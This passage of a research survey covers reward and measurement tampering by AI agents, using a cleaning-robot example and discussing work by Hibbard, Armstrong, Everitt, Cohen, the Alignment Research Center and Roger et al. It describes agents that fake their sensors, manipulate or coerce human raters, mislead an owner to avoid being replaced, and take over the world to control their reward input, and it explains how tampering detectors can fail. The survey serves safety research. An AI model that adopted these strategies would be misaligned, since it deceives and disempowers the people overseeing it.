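where $\pi$ is the policy the agent followed, $\hat\pi$ is an alternative, and $U_{Y_\pi}$ is the utility when the outcomes in $Y$ are held at the values they would have under $\pi$. With both benefits guaranteed, not taping is worth 6, which is more than 5, so the robot intended both.

The definition treats a foreseen side effect like an accident, following what lawyers call *direct* intent. Lawyers also recognize *indirect* intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain, such as the deaths of the passengers when someone blows up a plane to collect the insurance. The second robot knew it was about to spoil the camera's view and drove on. It has not tampered if tampering requires direct intent, but its owner has good reason to care about indirect intent too.

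*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines an *impact incentive*. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy makes that variable differ by more than a chosen amount from its value under a baseline policy. The definition ignores the agent's reasons, so it covers side effects. If the baseline is standing still, the robot that foresees the fall has an impact incentive on the camera. But a robot whose best plan includes wiping its lens has one too, so this definition, too, needs a standard for which changes are proper.

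The two cases also call for different remedies. A designer can score the robot as if it could not move the camera, which Carey calls a path-specific objective. The robot then gains nothing by driving into the tripod to point the camera at the white wall, but a robot that is merely in a hurry still takes the direct route. A penalty for any change to the camera would make the hurried robot go around the tripod. But Carey points out that this penalty also gives the agent a reason to keep the variable near its baseline, so the robot might stop its owner from moving the tripod.

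### Inferring intention from behaviour

Engineers usually can't read a robot's model of the world, so *The Reasons that Agents Act* also gives a behavioural test, in which they bring about the outcome themselves and see whether the agent changes what it does. Suppose they lay the camera on its side, facing the wall, before the robot starts. A robot that wanted the camera there no longer has a reason to hit the tripod, but a robot taking a short cut still has a reason to take the route that hits it. The paper proves that this test agrees with the original definition if the agent chooses optimally after every such change and abandons a policy only for a strictly better one.

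The paper applies the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. One agent, trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, kept moving right even when researchers placed a coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

A robot that has stopped learning could pass this test too easily. Suppose it was rewarded in training for ramming the tripod, and now rams it even when the camera is already on the floor. By the behavioural test, it does not intend the camera to fall, although it has the habit only because of the false reward. One alternative, suggested by Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, is to examine the training process, which would have produced a different habit if ramming had not been rewarded.

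*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the same definition of intention but applies it to the design, so an outcome is intentional if the algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause it. This works for a system built to deceive, but not for the robot, which nobody designed to ram tripods. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even an agent that does not plan can have intentions, because it has learned how much reward to expect from each state. It suggests a test of the agent's aims based on disappointment.

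An intervention may also change more than the outcome. In one example from *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. The added sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was, or made it weigh harmlessness more heavily against helpfulness. The refusal therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, although a naive reading would suggest so because the model's behaviour changed once the user already had the knowledge. A broader obstacle, described in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), is that context easily changes a language model's beliefs, and models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

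How much intention matters depends on what the definition is for. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls it reasonable to hold manufacturers to a higher standard when their agents cause harm intentionally than when the harm is negligent or accidental. An engineer who wants a reliable reward has to pick up the camera whether the robot knocked it down intentionally, negligently or by accident. Intention is most useful for predicting the robot's behavior, because a robot that knocked the camera down intentionally will probably do it again.

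### When the sensor is a person

Many systems learn from people's ratings, and a person is harder to treat as a sensor than a camera is. Suppose the owner now rates the floor every evening. The robot can affect the rating in several ways without touching the form on which the owner writes it:

| What the robot does | Is the owner aware of the influence? | Does the owner accept it? | Does the rating still follow the floor? |
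|---|---|---|---|
| Informs: points out a stain it removed under the sofa | Yes | Yes | More closely |
| Persuades: argues that scrubbing a faint mark would ruin the varnish | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a new standard |
| Manipulates: dims the lights before the owner comes in | No | Cannot | Less closely |
| Coerces: locks the door until it gets full marks | Yes | No | No |

The middle columns follow *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which treats influence as persuasion when people know about it and meaningfully assent, and as coercion when they know but don't assent. Manipulation usually requires that they don't know. A robot that tells the truth may still be manipulating people, just as someone might manipulate a friend into not boarding a plane by talking about recent crashes.

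The test of how a sensor responds is hard to apply to persuasion. Once the owner accepts the argument about varnish, the faint mark no longer lowers the rating, just as it wouldn't if a photograph covered that part of the lens. Designers can specify a camera's intended range, but people may revise their own standards. A definition that prohibited every change in how the rating depends on the floor would prohibit honest argument.

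Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation in terms of four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. None of them is easy to use.

An incentive exists if influencing the person would raise the system's reward in training. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive, and an untrained system could, with very low probability, manipulate someone by chance. Requiring intent would exclude such accidents, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Knowing which outcome a system intended may also not be enough to identify manipulation. *The Reasons that Agents Act* describes a recommender that can get a user to watch either by matching their taste or by showing addictive videos. Both policies earn the same reward and aim at the same outcome, so they have to be distinguished by their means.

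A definition of covert influence has to specify what the person is unaware of, which could be how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is running. The owner in the example can see that the room is dim without realising that the robot dimmed it to improve its rating. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

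To judge whether a system has harmed people, researchers must choose what to compare them with. If they compare people with how they were at the start, a reader who learns something from the news counts as harmed. If they compare people with how they would have changed without the system, they must decide what would replace it. For a recommender, the replacement could be random posts, posts in order of date, or a competitor's recommender. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues object that a program that teaches mathematics is useless unless it changes what students believe.

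*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) combines several of these features. It defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user, and uses shifts in belief to measure its effects. The size of a shift cannot by itself distinguish the second robot in the table from the third, since a good argument may change the owner's mind more than a dim lamp does. Telling them apart depends on whether the robot's objective is hidden from the owner.

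Carroll and colleagues class *feedback tampering* as a form of reward tampering in which the agent manipulates users into giving feedback that raises its reward without benefiting them. Kumar and colleagues model this with an automated personal assistant whose true reward is the user's satisfaction, judged by the user's idealised preferences "prior to any manipulation". Corruption is the difference between those preferences and the ones the user reports. This model gives the experimenter a true signal for comparison, but the signal's definition relies on the term "manipulation". The model also counts a sensible change of mind as corruption unless the idealised preferences already allow for it.

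In another example from Kumar and colleagues, the assistant increases the magnification of the user's screen. This mostly affects the user's work, but it may also make parts of a feedback survey harder to notice. By the test of intention, hiding those questions was a side effect if the assistant would have enlarged the text even with them already hidden. The user knows about the magnification and may have asked for it, and nobody is trying to steer them, so it is hard to call this manipulation. Yet the survey no longer measures what it did before. Kumar and colleagues expect such overlaps wherever the agent has to deal with the feedback-giver to do its job. An assistant cannot keep away from its supervisor the way a box-handling robot can.

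The methods that prevented tampering with blocks protect people less well. A persuasive argument for one action raises only that action's rating, and the proof for decoupled approval does not cover this kind of interference. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents still have an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well.

### Learning that the agent cannot steer

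Instead of defining manipulation, a designer can try to make it unprofitable. Armstrong and colleagues do this with uninfluenceable learning, the property mentioned earlier, under which no action can change what the right reward is. If $h$ is the agent's history, $\mu$ a possible environment and $R$ a reward function, then a fixed rule $\eta$ must exist such that

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

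In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a reward function. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. Whether the child can steer this process depends on what the parents would say.

If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them reveals the same fact. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is *riggable*, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

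The case between these is a process that is unriggable but still influenceable. Suppose all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Each parent is then equally likely to give either answer, so the child cannot expect to push the result toward banking, and the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable because of environments like the one in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". There, the right reward has to be banking if the child asks the mother and medicine if the child asks the father, and no fixed rule can give both answers.

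Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid. The agent could walk to either parent, to money (worth 10 under the banker's reward function) or to a stethoscope (worth 1 under the doctor's), and it lost 0.1 per step. They compared an ordinary learner with one whose reward function was set by what the mother *would* say if asked, treating her answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Its true reward | Learner using the mother's hypothetical answer |
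|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, although it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the learner knows that both parents would say "doctor". But as long as it doesn't ask, it gives each career a probability of one half, and by that mixed standard taking the money is worth $\tfrac12\times10-0.1=4.9$. The learner has corrupted its own learning without lying to anyone, changing anyone's mind or altering any message. Criteria for manipulation don't cover this, because the learner had no contact with a person. The cleaning robot's most similar act is turning the camera away from the dirt.

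The learner that uses the hypothetical answer relies on a general construction, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an example. Suppose an agent has to maximise the reward function that somebody will write and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can put its own reward function in the envelope. If it instead has to maximise what somebody *would have* written had no one switched it on, it gains nothing by doing this, because the function it writes is no evidence of what that person would have written.

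This removes the motive for manipulation, but it also discards honest information. If the cleaning robot maximises the rating its owner would have given had it never been switched on, it must ignore what the owner has since learned about varnish, and scrub the faint mark. The designers could choose a different default, such as the rating the owner would have given after an accurate report from the robot. That rating would take the varnish into account, but the designers would have to define an accurate report, including what it may leave out.

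Armstrong and colleagues mention two further drawbacks. A learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance. They also have to define the terms of the rule. If the process is to ask a parent, for example, they must specify what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

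## Goals about the world instead of about the input

A robot whose goal is a clean floor can't achieve it by putting a picture of a clean floor in front of its camera. If designers could give an agent a goal about the world, they might never have to decide which changes to its input count as tampering. But an agent knows the world only through its input, so designers need a way to give it such a goal without it turning back into a goal about the input.

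### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard proposed that the agent first infer a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, and then compute its utility from the state of that model. He took the idea from his own motives. He couldn't see his dogs as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged from this that they were reasonably happy. A film on television deludes his senses, but he knows it is make-believe, so it doesn't change what he believes about the dogs.

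In the formal version, the agent adopts the model $q$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations, given a prior $\rho(q)$ that favours short programs:

$$q=\arg\max_{q'}P(h\mid q')\,\rho(q').$$

The model has hidden variables, such as the state of the floor. If $z$ is one possible history of these variables, and $u_q(h,z)$ is the utility that goes with it, the agent averages over the possibilities:

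$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

Suppose the cleaning robot's utility is 1 if the floor is clean and 0 if not, and its model gives a probability of 0.2 that the floor is clean. The robot then tapes a photograph of a spotless floor to its lens. The history records the taping, so the model attributes the image to the photograph, and both the probability and the expected utility stay at 0.2. Scrubbing might raise them to 0.95. Hibbard sees no conflict with Ring and Orseau's argument that most agents would use a delusion box, because the agents in that argument computed utility from observations alone.

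Deluding itself may also lower the agent's score. In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can directly observe a variable that takes a new random value every four steps and stays constant in between. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages $(3+0.5)/4=0.875$. If it keeps the delusion box switched on, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5.

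Hibbard's conclusion that this agent will not delude itself is slightly too strong. The variable can't change during the three steps after each random draw, so the agent needs only one accurate observation every four steps and loses nothing by using the box for the other three. Hibbard notes a similar limit: in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. A goal about the world therefore removes the agent's incentive to deceive itself, but it may leave the agent indifferent to whether its camera works. For example, a robot that already knew where all the dirt was might cover the lens to keep it dry.

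Such a robot could also have a reason to mislead someone else. Its owner might watch the same camera and plan to replace the robot if the floor still looks dirty at noon. If the robot expects to finish cleaning by one o'clock, and expects its replacement to do worse, its goal of a clean floor gives it a reason to tape up the photograph for an hour.

The designers also have to tell the agent what to care about before the agent has learned a model that includes it. Hibbard proposes that they write a specification, such as a description or a set of images, which the agent later matches to something in its model. For example, if the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent must find John Smith in its model, and then his health. The match may fail, or several variables may fit. Hibbard accepts that the method can't work in every environment, but he expects designers to know enough about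 the physical world to write good specifications. Everitt and Hutter are less confident, because designers may find it very hard to write a utility function over the agent's internal state if that state is opaque to them, as in a neural network.

The model must be accurate too. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) replies that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. But a model can be good enough to prevent such accidents and still fail to distinguish the world from the input. The tomato-watering agent described earlier needed a model that tracked the real tomatoes, and its researchers had to supply it.

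### Rewards for beliefs and for histories

Hibbard supported his proposal with two examples. Everitt and colleagues looked for general conditions under which it works. Their agent has a predictive model that condenses its history into a *belief state* $B_t$, which holds whatever helps it to predict future observations. The reward function scores this belief state instead of the latest image:

$$R_t=R(B_t;\Theta^R).$$

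This prevents input tampering only if the belief state represents what the designers care about. An agent that learns by predicting observations benefits from tracking the real floor only if some later observation could reveal it. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent can clear the fake diamonds from its view, so it has to remember where the real diamond is to predict well. If nobody could ever remove the photograph from the cleaning robot's lens, tracking the dirt would not improve the robot's predictions.

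The reward function also has to interpret the belief state correctly. If it gives the same reward for believing there is a photograph of a clean floor as for believing the floor is clean, the agent can get the reward without cleaning the floor.

Finally, the agent should have no motive to alter its own predictive model. For example, the model might represent 90 percent confidence that the floor is clean as $(0.9, 0.1)$, then represent the same confidence as $(0.1, 0.9)$ after more training. A fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, so an agent that foresees this may try to preserve its present model. An agent that plans as if its present model will stay in use has no motive to influence later ones, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

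The causal influence diagram supports only this last result. A path still runs from the covered lens through the image to the belief state and the reward. The diagram can't show what the belief state represents or how the reward function uses it, and both affect whether the agent can gain by covering the lens.

Everitt and colleagues argue that a reward computed from the input can, in principle, be enough if the reward function has the whole history of observations and actions. As long as some deterministic policy reliably does the task, the reward function can compare the history with that policy and give reward only while they match. In the diamond grid, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, moves right and then stops. An agent that detours to the fake-diamond tile would get no reward, however many diamonds it saw afterwards.

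This has little practical use, because it would usually be easier to program the policy directly. It also fails if the agent can replace the reward function, since the original function then no longer determines the reward. But it clarifies what a goal about the world is. A belief state only summarises the history, so a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based one can, and Hibbard's $u(h)$ is also a function of the history. All of these agents have the same information as an agent that wants a pleasing image. They differ in how they calculate a score from that information, especially in whether the calculation accounts for what the agent has done to its camera.

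### An apricot on a plate

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets out the problem for agents that learn from rewards. The designers want an apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a camera, and a person presses a reward button on seeing an apricot there. The entry describes this with four kinds of variable:

- $E_{1,t},\dots,E_{n,t}$ are latent variables that describe the room at time $t$, and $E_{1,t}$ is 1 if there is an apricot on the plate.
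- $S_t$ is the camera image, a complicated function of the latent variables.
- $A_t$ is the agent's action, which helps to determine the latent variables at the next step.
- $R_t$ is the reward, which depends on the latent variables and the action.

Early in training, the designers restrict the agent's actions. Within these limits, only the first $m$ latent variables ever change, and the reward is accurate:

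$$E_{m+1,t}=\dots=E_{n,t}=0\;\Rightarrow\;R_t=E_{1,t}.$$

Later they lift the restriction, and some of the remaining variables offer easier ways to get the reward without an apricot.

Let $E_2$ be 1 if a plastic apricot is on the plate, and suppose the person can't tell it from a real one. Attempts to fetch a real apricot succeed 60 percent of the time, and attempts to make a plastic one succeed 90 percent of the time. As long as the agent can't make plastic apricots, it learns to fetch real ones, and we can't tell from its behaviour whether it is pursuing $E_1$ or $R$. Once it can make them, an agent that pursues $R$ switches to plastic. Its average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and the average of $E_1$ falls from 0.6 to 0.

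A solution should keep working as the agent becomes more capable, so that the agent uses its new abilities to get real apricots onto plates more reliably. The solution also must not rely on a sensor that the agent can never reach. If it does, the agent may have learned to pursue some feature of the image that tracks apricots only because the experimenters kept the agent from breaking the link, and a more capable agent could break it by putting a screen in front of the camera.

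One approach is to train the agent not to tamper. The designers widen its range of actions several times to give it new ways to tamper, and use an extra signal $Q$ to mark the rewards that come from tampering. They then switch $Q$ off, widen the range again, and hope that what the agent learned from the labelled cases carries over to new ones.

The other approach is to identify the latent cause of the signal. While the agent is passive and can't interfere, the designers use statistical methods for causal models to identify $E_1$ as the variable that causes the reward. The agent then pursues $E_1$, even once it can break the link between $E_1$ and its input.

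The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky comments in the entry that training against tampering is probably closer to something people could try with existing tools, but seems an ad hoc answer to a deep problem. It might teach the agent only to avoid one kind of interference that it causes itself. He is more hopeful that an agent built to identify causes would keep working for apricots if somebody else interfered with the reward button.

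Suppose a visitor leaves a plastic apricot on the plate. An agent that has learned only not to tamper has done nothing forbidden and gets the reward anyway, so it has no reason to fetch a real apricot. An agent that pursues $E_1$ would still have a reason to fetch one. Everitt and Hutter concede that their constraint on beliefs has a similar gap. The constraint removes the agent's motive to jam its reward sensor but doesn't guarantee that nobody else will jam it.

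Identifying causes therefore avoids the problem of attribution, because the agent has the same reason to uncover its lens whether the robot, a visitor or a draught covered it. The agent can still make mistakes. If the visitor's apricot fools both the agent and the person, the agent will leave the plate as it is.

### The number on the box and the number in the camera

An agent can identify the cause of a reward only if something in its data separates $E_1$ from everything else that accompanied the reward. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an agent cannot tell from any observation whether a reward stands for a state of the world or for the sending of the reward.

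Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. The box is always right, so judging the world poses no difficulty. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Two models explain all of the agent's past rewards equally well: a *distal* model, in which the reward equals the number on the box, and a *proximal* model, in which it equals the number the camera records.

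The argument makes six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

1. It forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out with a strong bias against the proximal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. It has a wide enough range of actions that some plan for taking over the world would probably work.
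6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

An agent that is good at forming hypotheses and has no strong bias will take both models seriously. If it values information and can get it without giving up much, it will test them. For instance, it can put a sheet of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera while the box shows 0.3. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.3 and the proximal model predicts 1. The reward is 1, because of how the engineers connected the equipment, so the agent abandons the distal model. Its best plan is now to control the camera's input and stop anyone from ever interfering. The last two assumptions imply that it will probably succeed.

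The agent doesn't have to think the proximal model likely. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, and the test takes one step, during which the agent does no work. If the distal model is right, the agent loses 0.6. If the proximal model is right, the agent can leave the paper in place and earn 1 per step, a gain of 0.4 at each of its $T$ steps. With probability $p$ on the proximal model, the test is worthwhile when

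$$0.4\,pT>0.6\,(1-p),\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.4T}.$$

An agent that plans 1,000 steps ahead will run the test if $p$ is above about 0.0015. An agent that plans only five steps ahead needs $p$ to be above 0.23.

No experiment could have refuted the proximal model, because the reward does pass through the camera. This is a serious problem for the plan to identify the cause of the apricot reward. A passive agent can't tell whether the apricot or the button press causes the reward, and an agent that can experiment will find that pressing the button produces it.

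The argument as it stands doesn't apply to Hibbard's agent, because its designers specify its goal in advance and send it no rewards. But the same ambiguity can arise when the agent matches the specification to its model. If the specification is a set of pictures of clean floors, the variable "the image shows a clean floor" fits the pictures at least as well as the variable "the floor is clean".

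Some replies deny one of the assumptions. Cohen expects a chess program to have a strong bias against the proximal model, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards loses relatively more by experimenting, as the calculation shows. Cohen has also designed an agent that judges each plan by the most pessimistic of many plausible models, instead of weighing uncertainty in the usual way, so it avoids plans unlike anything it has seen before. Each of these designs limits the agent, which must operate in a narrow world, ignore the long term, or pass up new ideas.

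The podcast's hosts suggested another remedy: showing the agent the sheet of paper during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need a signal for this, such as a second button. The agent could then adopt the model "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the second button". The signal $Q$ in the apricot problem has the same weakness. But the second-button model is more complicated than the old one, and Cohen thinks that enough such complications might lead the agent to disregard it. He would like other researchers to investigate this.

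### Whether agents pursue reward

A different reply is that a trained agent need not seek reward at all. The host of Hear This Idea put this view to Cohen and associated it with Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target*. On this view, reward is used to select policies during training, and the selected policy need not represent reward or have it as a goal. The host compared training to dog breeding, where someone picks the best performer from a litter of ten and breeds from it without any of the dogs learning that a selection took place.

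The CoinRun agent described earlier supports this view. It kept moving right even with a coin directly in front of it, so it was pursuing neither the coin nor the reward.

Cohen's main answer is that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks has to treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation, whatever people call it. In a series of new video games, for example, the agent can't know in advance what counts as success in each one, so it has to rely on an observation such as the score. Cohen also finds it hard to believe that an agent could collect reward far better than any person without trying to. He thinks some of the disagreement is about wording. "It just wants to win at chess" and "it is convinced that reward comes only from winning at chess" describe the same agent, but he thinks the second makes it clearer how strong a bias such an agent needs.

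Cohen regards failures like the CoinRun agent's as a sign of limited ability. A capable agent that was unsure whether to go right or get the coin would try one and change course if no reward came. An agent that no longer saw its reward after training couldn't do this, but he expects such agents to be less useful.

The host also pointed out that natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but few people make that their aim. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and can test a trait only on real lives. Sperm banks are too recent for human motives to have adapted to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test policies in imagined situations, including ones that have never come up, and discard the policies that earn less reward.

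These answers show that a versatile agent must use some signal as evidence, but not that it must want the signal. A new employee reads her appraisals to learn what the firm expects, but she may not want to forge one, because she already wants to do the job well. An agent with a settled aim like hers would regard the sheet of paper as spoiling its evidence. In Cohen's terms, it would have a strong bias against the proximal model. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether training tends to produce that bias, which can't be determined by arguing about what reward is.

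Even if Turner is right, designers still have reason to worry. Training reinforces whatever earned reward, so agents that come across a way to tamper during training can learn to do it whether or not they represent reward, as the agents that learned to push the reward blocks may have done. An agent that never comes across a way to tamper will learn some other aim, but this could be anything that coincided with reward in training, such as moving to the right.

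### Which part of the world is meant

Designers could try to give an agent the employee's attitude. Everitt and colleagues describe *direct learning*, in which the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function and treats what its users say or do only as evidence about that function. Under assumptions similar to those for their other designs, the agent's only motive for influencing this evidence is to make it more informative.

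But the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from data how the evidence relates to that reward. The designers have to specify how probable each piece of evidence would be under each possible intended reward function. One proposal is to assume that users act more or less rationally to get what they want. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't describe evidence the agent has altered by tampering. To cover such evidence, the designers would have to specify how tampering changes it.

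The cleaning robot shows what they have to choose between. Suppose that none of the shortcuts in this table was available in training, so that all five variables always agreed with the reward:

| What the robot tries to bring about | A shortcut that achieves it |
|---|---|
| The image file shows a clean floor | Overwriting the file |
| The light on the sensor chip looks like light from a clean floor | Taping a photograph to the lens |
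| The light in front of the lens looks like light from a clean floor | Hanging a photograph in front of the camera |
| The floor has no dirt on it | Sweeping the dirt under the sofa cushions |
| The house has no dirt in it | Keeping the family out |

The first three shortcuts are tampering, and the last two are gaming. Giving the robot either of the last two goals removes its motive to fake its own evidence, without the designer having to list forbidden acts. But the rewards fit all five goals equally well, so the designer can't use them to choose between the goals. To choose, the designer has to know that the camera is meant to measure the floor rather than the light that reaches the camera.

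## Recognising tampering from trusted examples

Designers who can't say exactly what a camera should measure may still know of times when it measured the right thing. If they watched the cleaning robot scrub the floor and then checked it themselves, they know that the camera's image of a clean floor was accurate. Several researchers have tried using a collection of such examples instead of a definition, and looking for readings that differ from them.

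### The guarded diamond

The best-known illustration comes from the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI alignment. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined a diamond in a vault watched by cameras, and an AI system that predicts what the cameras will show. The cameras show a diamond if it stays in the vault, but also if a robber takes it and feeds them a false picture. An AI that chooses actions by their predicted results may therefore choose ones that only look good, as the Alignment Research Center warns in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*

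The system may well represent the theft internally, because working out what happens in the vault helps it predict the pictures. Eliciting latent knowledge means training it to report such beliefs honestly. The obvious method is to ask it about cases where people know the answer and reward it for correct answers.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that this can fail even if every reward in training is correct. The system may become an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. For example, the robot's owner might check its answers about 1,000 images, all taken through an uncovered lens. An honest robot and an evaluation simulator would both get all 1,000 right, so the examples don't favour either one. Once a photograph covers the lens, the honest robot says the floor is dirty and the simulator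 says it is clean.

The theorem shows only that training *may* produce the simulator, and it assumes that training does not favour one system over another that does equally well on the examples. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, then every system that does as well as possible is a simulator. But the proof covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour. Researchers could still look inside the system, or use several measurements at once.

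### Four datasets

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues tried both in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They define *measurement tampering* as manipulating several measurements so that they all indicate a good outcome that did not happen. Each example in their datasets has a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true answer. In the *trusted set*, the measurements always match the truth. The *untrusted set* is wider and harder, and includes *fake positives*, where every measurement is positive but the outcome did not happen. A detector has to distinguish these from *real positives* without seeing any true answers from the untrusted set.

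| Dataset | Outcome to detect | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Python program leaves a "diamond" in a list | Greatest shine in the list, greatest hardness, and whether the printed list mentions a diamond | The program swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock and rewrites the other two checks |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The AI forges the website and the records |
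| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited text contains joy, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description says | Results of the program's tests | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first, and every test adds a number to itself |

The faulty function games a weak check but doesn't interfere with its tests. By the distinction used so far, that isn't tampering, so a detector could do well on this dataset without recognising tampering.

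Roger and colleagues had to know a lot about tampering to build the trusted sets. For the vault, they wrote 29 templates for actions that could not fool the measurements, and 76 harder ones used only in the untrusted set. For function correctness, they trusted functions of up to four lines, after removing the incorrect ones that passed any test.

The vault's final evaluation also excluded cases where the diamond was still there but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. This is like taping a photograph over the lens when the floor is already clean. A diamond detector should accept such a case, while a tampering detector should flag it. Roger and colleagues left these cases out because either kind of detector could remove the incentive to tamper. That is reasonable for training an agent, but it means a high score does not establish that a detector recognises tampering.

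### The methods and their results

Each method started with a language model, and most first trained it to predict the measurements. The simplest baselines either trained a model on the trusted set alone or used its predictions of the measurements directly. Four other methods tried to make better use of the untrusted set:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* relies on measurements that disagree, which may be the result of a failed attempt. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, learns to separate these cases from trusted ones. The hope is that it will also react to successful tampering.
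- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in case the fake positives look stranger than the real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted set with what remains.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* leaves part of the untrusted set out of training for the combined prediction, so that the model has less reason to base that prediction on signs of tampering.

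The paper scores each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On the vault dataset, all four methods beat the baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to a probe trained on the true answers. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect, and some detectors trained on trusted examples ranked the fake positives above the real ones. Probing for evidence of tampering beat the baselines on text properties, but none of the four methods beat them on function correctness.

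How well the models predict measurements partly explains this pattern. Their AUROC for individual measurements was 0.97 on the vault and 0.92 on the stories, but 0.84 on text properties and 0.77 on function correctness. Disagreement between measurements is also poor evidence of tampering in the last two datasets. For example, a faulty function can pass one test and fail another without any tampering.

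These are early results from models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Roger and colleagues also planted the fake positives themselves instead of training an agent that might find its own way to tamper with the measurements.

### Making the usual reason formal

The benchmark draws on *mechanistic anomaly detection*, a proposal for checking whether a reading is positive for its usual reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it using the diamond example. On trusted examples, the predicted images stay the same because light reflects from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the images still stay the same, but this explanation no longer accounts for them.

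This anomaly detector looks for unusual processing, whereas an ordinary one looks for unusual inputs. It could therefore accept a strange scene that the model processes normally and flag an ordinary-looking scene that the model processes unusually. The explanation has to be about the model's own computation. Saying that the model predicts a diamond because its training rewarded accuracy would be true in every case, so it wouldn't distinguish tampering from normal cases.

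Nobody can expect to prove how a large network produces each prediction, so the Center has been trying to formalise heuristic arguments, a weaker kind of explanation that new information can overturn. Filan (2023) introduces an interview with Mark Xu of the Center by describing the hope that this work will define a mechanistic anomaly mathematically.

The Center's simplest version assumes $N$ separate reasons for a positive reading, where reason $k$ occurs with probability $p_k$ in the trusted set. The designers choose a small number $\varepsilon$ that they believe is larger than the share of positive readings due to bad reasons. A set of reasons $S$ is then *plausibly good* if it accounts for nearly all of the positive readings:

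$$\sum_{k\in S}p_k\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k.$$

For a new positive reading, the test finds the plausibly good set that explains the least of it. If that set explains little or nothing, the test flags the reading. When a single reason $j$ is wholly responsible, this becomes a simple rule. Some plausibly good set leaves out $j$, and the test therefore flags the reading, exactly when

$$\frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}\le\varepsilon.$$

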